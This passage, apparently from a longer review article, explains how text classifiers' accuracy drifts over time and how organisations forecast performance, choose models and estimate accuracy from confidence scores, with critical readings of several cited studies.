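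These errors are for forecasts of one year or one month ahead, which require the shop to have labelled texts from every earlier period. Most of the test texts are older than the models, so a "future" year in the experiment had usually already passed when the model was built. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models becoming outdated than the paper's title might suggest. They mainly show that texts from neighbouring years are similarly difficult.

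On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, the latest month's score predicted performance with 45% less error than the mean of all months. The reduction was still 39% when only months after each model's training cutoff were used. This check was not repeated for text classification.

### Choosing a model and its training examples

An organization choosing a model often cares more about which model will be best next year than about its exact score. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict the best model for classifying research papers by their titles in each of 11 years. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest mean past score every time, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of those years. Qwen had overtaken Llama on later papers, but the many earlier years kept Llama's average higher.

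They describe this as the most severe case in their data. They count a choice as a serious mistake if the chosen model turns out to be more than two points worse than the best available. Forecasts that gave more weight to recent years roughly halved the rate of these mistakes.

The latest month's score predicted the next month's scores more accurately than the long-run mean, but it was worse at picking the best model. When a month's texts are unusually hard, every model's score falls, and a forecast that is off by the same amount for every model still ranks them correctly. Using the latest month mostly reduced these shared errors. With them removed, its advantage over the mean shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%, whereas the forecasting model Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3% and chose better models.

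Recent examples were also more useful for training. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability, using either examples from all earlier years or the same number from the latest year alone. Accuracy in the following year was 2.63 points higher on average with the recent examples than with those from all earlier years, and it was higher in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples. This comparison applies to an organization that can pay for a fixed number of new labels. It does not show that the organization should discard labels it already has.

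### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling recent texts takes time and money, so many organisations monitor a classifier through its own outputs. They usually track confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate accuracy from confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

Suppose a classifier labels 85% of a shop's old reviews correctly. The shop finds the level that the classifier's confidence exceeds on 85% of those reviews, say 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 78% of the new reviews, its estimated accuracy on them is 78%. In tests on image and language datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

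Another approach uses the straight-line relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that when this relationship is strong, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow the same line. A tester can measure agreement without labels, use it to find the line, and then estimate a model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. The method is less promising for tasks such as natural language inference, where BOSS often found no straight-line relationship.

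No method can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled texts under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues prove that such an estimate requires an assumption about how the relationship between texts and labels has changed. In their example, the same new texts are compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, but the classifier's error rate differs between the two cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(y | x) stays the same, which rules out concept shift.

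### Confidence during major events

*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2025) follows three BERT-type sentiment models through two major events. All the posts had human labels, so the study could compare the models' confidence with their accuracy.

| | COVID-19 tweets | US election posts on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,874 | 2,405 |
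| Average accuracy | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| Largest drop in accuracy | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Largest drop in confidence | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Confidence fell in both cases, but only about half as much as accuracy. A company that treated a 13% drop in confidence as a 13% drop in accuracy would have missed about half of the loss.

The 23.4% drop is the worst result over the whole period, and chance may account for much of it. Bansal and Gangwani calculate their measures by day and say the tweets cover more than 390 days, or about 25 per day. Accuracy on 25 tweets has a margin of error of about 17 points, so over hundreds of days some large drops would occur even if nothing had changed. The paper also dates the tweets to January–June 2020, which is only half as long. It gives a range of 15.6% to 23.4% for the largest drop in accuracy, but these are the results for the two events, not a confidence interval.

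The evidence that confidence tracks accuracy is also weak. The paper mentions a strong correlation with performance, but the coefficient it reports, −0.824, is between confidence and entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are and is calculated from the same outputs as confidence, so this correlation doesn't show whether the predictions are right. The only remaining support is that the event with the larger drop in accuracy also had the larger drop in confidence, which is encouraging but based on only two events.

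Work on image classifiers gives firmer support. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found that the change in average confidence predicted accuracy under many kinds of shift, while common measures of the distance between two sets of images did not predict it reliably.

### Errors that confidence does not reveal

A fall in confidence is a reason to check some labels, but accuracy can also fall while confidence stays steady. After a concept shift, such as a decision to count three-star reviews as negative, the classifier gives the same labels with the same confidence as before, and some of them are now wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this with credit data. When only the relationship between applicants and outcomes changed, every label-free measure stayed exactly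 the same. These measures use only a model's inputs and outputs, so this kind of change cannot affect them.

Accuracy can also fall unnoticed when the inputs do change. In a simulation that also used no text, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable warning from any label-free monitor. The monitors raised occasional alarms, but these began before any real change and were unrelated to its size. False alarms are common with such monitors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the changes monitors detect do not always affect a model's performance.

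For large language models, how a tester obtains the confidence score also matters. The tester can train a separate model to predict which answers will be right, but *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) argues that such a model mostly learns which kinds of question were easy in its training data, and that this knowledge does not carry over when the questions change. The tester can instead use signals from the language model itself, such as the probabilities of the tokens it writes, which need no training data.

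Organizations may also use confidence to decide which labels to accept automatically and which to send to a person. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a cut-off intended to keep accepted answers 95% accurate. Accuracy fell below 95% on datasets that the scoring model had not been trained on. The paper recommends that people also review a share of the high-confidence answers. Reviewers who check only low-confidence answers will miss high-confidence mistakes, which a new meaning or a changed rule can cause.
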